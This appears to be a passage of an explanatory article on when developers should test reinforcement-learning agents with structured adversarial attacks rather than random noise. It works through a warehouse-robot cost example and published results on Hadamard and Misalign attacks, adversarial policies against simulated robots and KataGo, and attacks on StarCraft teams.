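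Sometimes the attacker has too little access to do much better than noise. Andam and colleagues' Hadamard patterns, for example, barely beat noise in some StarCraft tasks. The small gap may be real for an attacker with such limited access, but one who can read the policy's weights could still do far more damage.

Finally, noise and the attack may tie because the agent already fails without either. Zhang and colleagues trained one Walker2d agent with the critic attack active during half of the training steps, and it never learned to walk. It scored about −11 without interference, and between −10.6 and −11.6 under noise and every designed attack. A smaller budget can reveal a difference if noise drives the return to its floor, but not if the agent fails even when undisturbed.

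## When is a structured attack worth designing?

A structured attack is worth designing if its result could change what the developer does next, such as whether to release the agent or modify it first, and if the benefit of that change justifies the effort. The benefit depends on how likely an intelligent attacker is, what the attacker could know, and how much harm a failure would do.

The computation an attack needs varies widely. FGSM needs one gradient per step. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained an attacker against a simulated robot in about 8 hours on four processor cores. An attack on the Go program KataGo, described below, took on the order of 2,000 days on a single graphics processor.

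### The same attack after two noise results

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is about to put robots in a warehouse. It estimates a 10% chance that someone will attack them and a loss of $2 million if the attack works, so a vulnerable agent carries an expected loss of $200,000. Training against attacks costs $120,000 and prevents $160,000 (80%) of that loss. It therefore saves a net $40,000 if the agent is vulnerable and wastes $120,000 if it is not. A structured attack costs $10,000 to build and run, and it exposes 90% of vulnerable agents.

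The table takes the chance that the agent is vulnerable from the earlier Bayesian example.

| Result of the noise test | Chance that the agent is vulnerable | Gain from defending at once | Gain from attacking first and defending only if the attack works | Value of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 70% | −8,000 | 25,200 | 25,200 |
| Noise is harmless | 68% | −11,300 | 24,500 | 24,500 |
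| Noise does harm | 96% | 33,400 | 34,500 | 1,100 |

The gains do not include the attack's cost of 10,000. The company can always do nothing and gain 0, so the attack's value is the gain from attacking first minus either the gain from defending immediately or 0, whichever is larger.

If random noise doesn't harm the agent in testing, the value of a structured attack falls by only 700 and is still more than twice the attack's cost. If the noise does harm the agent, a structured attack is a waste of money for now, because the agent is almost certainly vulnerable and the company already has enough reason to act.

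In that case, the company should first fix the failures caused by noise. Suppose the test noise was no larger than the robots' real sensor error, and such noise makes them fail on 2% of 100,000 deliveries a year, at a cost of 50 per failure. These failures cost 100,000 a year even without an attacker. If retraining with noise costs 20,000 and prevents 90% of them, it pays for itself within three months. Retraining also changes the policy, so an attack designed beforehand would test an agent that the company is about to replace. Once noise no longer hurts the robots, the company faces the same decision as if the test had found noise harmless, because noise-trained agents can still fail under structured attacks.

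The conclusion is sensitive to the other figures:

- If the chance of an attack is 1%, a vulnerable agent carries an expected loss of only 20,000. No test result would justify a defence that costs 120,000, so the structured attack is worth nothing.
- If a successful attack would cost 20 million, the company should defend the robots even if the structured attack fails, because there is still an 18% chance that it missed a weakness. The attack is then useful mainly for checking whether the defence worked.
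- If the structured attack is weak and exposes only 20% of vulnerable agents, its value after a harmless noise test falls to 5,400, which is less than it costs.

The value of attacking first also depends on the price of the defence. Alternately training an agent and a learned attacker takes about twice as many steps in the environment, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method avoids the extra steps by deriving the attacker's value estimates from the agent's. If a method like this halved the price of the defence to 60,000, the company should defend at once even after a noise test that did no harm, and the value of attacking first would fall from 24,500 to 12,400.

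### Between noise and the policy's weights

A white-box attack is often the easiest structured attack for developers to build. If it does great harm, they still need to know whether a realistic attacker could do as much with less information. Andam and colleagues designed two attacks for an attacker with limited information, both aimed at teams of cooperating agents. They reasoned that a team works well only if its members agree about what is happening, so the attacker tries to make them disagree.

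The Hadamard attack needs no more access than noise does. If two agents have to catch a target together, the attacker shifts the target's apparent position in one direction for the first agent and in a perpendicular direction for the second, so they head for different places. Opposite directions would separate two agents further, but three agents cannot all be pushed in opposite directions. Perpendicular directions work for larger teams, as long as there are at least as many readings as agents.

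With four agents and four readings, the attacker can use these patterns, where each sign is a change of the full budget up or down:

| Agent | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + |

Any two rows match in two places and differ in two, so they are at right angles. Each repeat of the construction doubles the table's size, so it can be made as large as necessary. If the number of readings is not a power of two, the attack leaves the extra readings unchanged.

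In all six warehouse tasks, in which robots fetch shelves, the Hadamard attack did more harm than the most damaging of five kinds of noise. In three of the six StarCraft tasks, in which agents command soldiers in a battle, it did barely more harm than noise. The readings that the attack leaves unchanged do not explain the difference, because it changes a larger share of the readings in one of those three StarCraft tasks (256 of 285) than in two of the warehouse tasks (128 of 183).

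The right angles between the Hadamard patterns may not be the main reason for the attack's success either. With 71 readings, two patterns of random signs typically match in 31 to 40 places, which puts them nearly at right angles too. The Hadamard patterns also stay the same from step to step, so their effects can build up, while most random noise changes direction constantly. Andam and colleagues included one kind of noise that persists, but it pushes nearly all the readings upward. A random sign pattern held fixed for the whole episode would be a better control.

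The Misalign attack also needs to read the observations, but not the actions or rewards. The attacker first records observations and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. This is possible because teammates often see the same things. During the attack, PGD looks for the perturbations that make the predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

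Here $n$ is the number of agents, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation and $o_{-i}$ is the observations of all the other agents. The gradient comes from the attacker's own network, so the attacker doesn't need the policy or a copy of it. For example, if two robots see the same shelf, the attack might shift it to the left in one robot's observation and to the right in the other's.

Misalign did more harm than an attack on an imitation of the policy at many budgets in five of the six StarCraft tasks, and in two of them it did almost as much harm as a white-box attack. In the food-collecting game, either Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the imitation attack in 6 of 10 tasks. But the imitation was trained on only 5,000 steps of recorded play, and an attacker who recorded more might train a better one. Misalign often worked well with 1,000 steps. It was less useful when the agents could see only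 their immediate surroundings, because their observations had little in common.

If Misalign works, keeping the policy's weights secret is not enough protection. Encrypting the link between the sensors and the agents would stop the eavesdropping that Misalign needs, but it would not stop an attacker who spoofs the sensors with Hadamard patterns. A developer who expects attackers to have no more access than that can test with the Hadamard attack, which takes about as much work as a noise test because it requires no training.

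### Attacks that leave the sensors alone

A noise test covers only the channel it disturbs. A pedestrian cannot add noise to a self-driving car's camera, but can step into the road. Gleave and colleagues studied attackers who can act only in the environment they share with the victim. They used two-player games between simulated robots whose policies had trained against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The attacker trained a new opponent against one fixed victim for 20 million steps, without access to the victim's weights.

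In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The table shows how often each kind of blocker won.

| Blocker | Games won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trained opponent | 47% |
| Opponent trained to beat this runner | 86% |
| Opponent that moves at random | under 1% |
| Opponent that applies no force at its joints | under 1% |

The blocker trained to beat this runner never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A limp opponent presumably collapses too, so the unfamiliar sight of an opponent on the ground was not enough to defeat the runner.

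Gleave and colleagues then fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position. The runner won 99% of games against the same blocker, which shows that the harm came from what the runner saw. Training the runner further against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but a newly trained blocker won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

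Random opponents can win a substantial share of games, and trained opponents sometimes do worse than ordinary ones. In a penalty shootout, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims. In simulated sumo wrestling, where the attacker loses if it falls, the trained opponent won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three victims, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

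*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) later found the same kind of weakness in a much stronger agent, the Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human. An opponent trained against KataGo won more than 97% of games, using only legal moves to lure it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, although the same opponent loses to amateurs. The attacker needed a copy of KataGo to query during training, but human experts later learned to carry out the strategy themselves.

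*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo with defences against this attack. The next table gives results for newly trained opponents. More search makes KataGo stronger, and 64 search steps per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
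|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| Practised on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

The defences worked against the attacks used to train them. The version in the last row beat all eight earlier attackers from its training but still lost to new ones. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. KataGo had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which is a much more demanding test than random moves, and this had not exposed the weakness.

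An attacker can also interfere with the agents' actions. Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and structured interference on cooperating StarCraft teams. The random attack adds noise to one agent's observation at each step and, 30% of the time, makes one agent take a random legal action. The structured attack splits the team into two groups, hides each from the other, and sometimes replaces a group's actions with those that reveal least about what the other group is doing. The replacement actions usually make the agents retreat. The table shows the percentage of battles that ordinary teams won.

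| Team | No interference | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers | 99 | 61 | 6 |
| 5 mixed units | 98 | 75 | 3 |
| 8 marines | 93 | 83 | 7 |
| 9 mixed units | 99 | 85 | 19 |
| 10 mixed units | 99 | 81 | 0 |

The attack budgets differ, so better choices explain only part of the gap. In the three smaller teams, the chosen attack could replace actions at every step. In the larger teams, it replaced them 25% of the time but could affect up to four agents at once.

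Another structured attack in the same study, which picks actions with a low estimated value, harmed both three-agent teams less than random interference did. But it changed only the agents' actions, while the random interference changed both actions and observations. A developer worried about faulty motors or hijacked commands should therefore test random actions separately from random observations.

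### What if there is no attacker?

If nobody has a motive to attack, realistic noise is the right test, and a worst-case perturbation may be irrelevant. In the earlier example with 376 equally weighted inputs, random noise produced half the attacker's effect less than once in $10^{20}$ draws. A thousand robots that each take 50 readings a second for ten years make about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ draws. The chance that any of them receives noise that harmful is less than one in a million, so defending against it would waste money.

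This argument fails if the real disturbances are not independent noise, as when a sensor drifts or a teammate breaks down. Lee and colleagues removed one randomly chosen agent from each team before the battle, a failure that can happen without an attacker. The table gives the percentage of battles won after different kinds of training.

| Team | Ordinary training | Random observation noise | Random actions | Chosen interference |
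|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 stalkers | 5 | 22 | 13 | 94 |
| 5 mixed units | 0 | 3 | 2 | 82 |
| 8 marines | 13 | 10 | 22 | 87 |
| 9 mixed units | 81 | 81 | 81 | 99 |
| 10 mixed units | 51 | 72 | 81 | 93 |

Training against the chosen attack helped every team, usually by far more than random noise did. The comparison somewhat favors this attack, because Lee and colleagues used the missing-teammate test to choose some of its settings. The training probably helped because hiding half of the team resembles losing a teammate. After training against FGSM, by contrast, the eight marines won only 22% of battles and the three marines won 1%. If there is no attacker, a structured attack is worth building when it imitates a fault that could occur, or when it searches for rare failures in ordinary conditions, as Uesato and colleagues' search over starting conditions did.

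Another objection is that an attack can be too strong for any agent to cope with. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open country can lose almost all its sight and still recover. If it loses its sight on the bridge, it will probably fall off, however long it has trained. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, training against this attack teaches the agent nothing useful. In a small grid world, an agent that planned for the worst case became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal.

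The paper's remedy is to adjust the attack's strength to the situation. An attack is acceptable only if an agent that has adapted to it could still earn

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{normal}}$ is the best expected return without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best under the strongest attack, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If these returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach. It can then be strong in open country but has to be weak on the bridge. Since nobody knows the best possible returns for a complicated task, the method estimates them using a slowly updated copy of the agent.

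On HalfCheetah, agents trained this way with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward than agents trained at a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength, both without an attack and at every strength tested. Agents trained at a fixed strength did well mainly at that strength.

These experiments concern training, but the same problem affects how a tester interprets a result. If an attack makes the task impossible, a low return shows that the attack is strong but is little evidence about the policy. As with noise, the tester can check this by training another agent under the same conditions. A failure by the new agent is again hard to interpret, but a success shows that the original policy has a weakness the developer can fix.

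The new agent may also succeed by taking another route. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in heavy fog. Work on keeping the agent's steps steady would not reveal a wrong choice of bridge. The developer can find that mistake without designing an attack, by running whole episodes in realistic fog and comparing the returns on the two routes.
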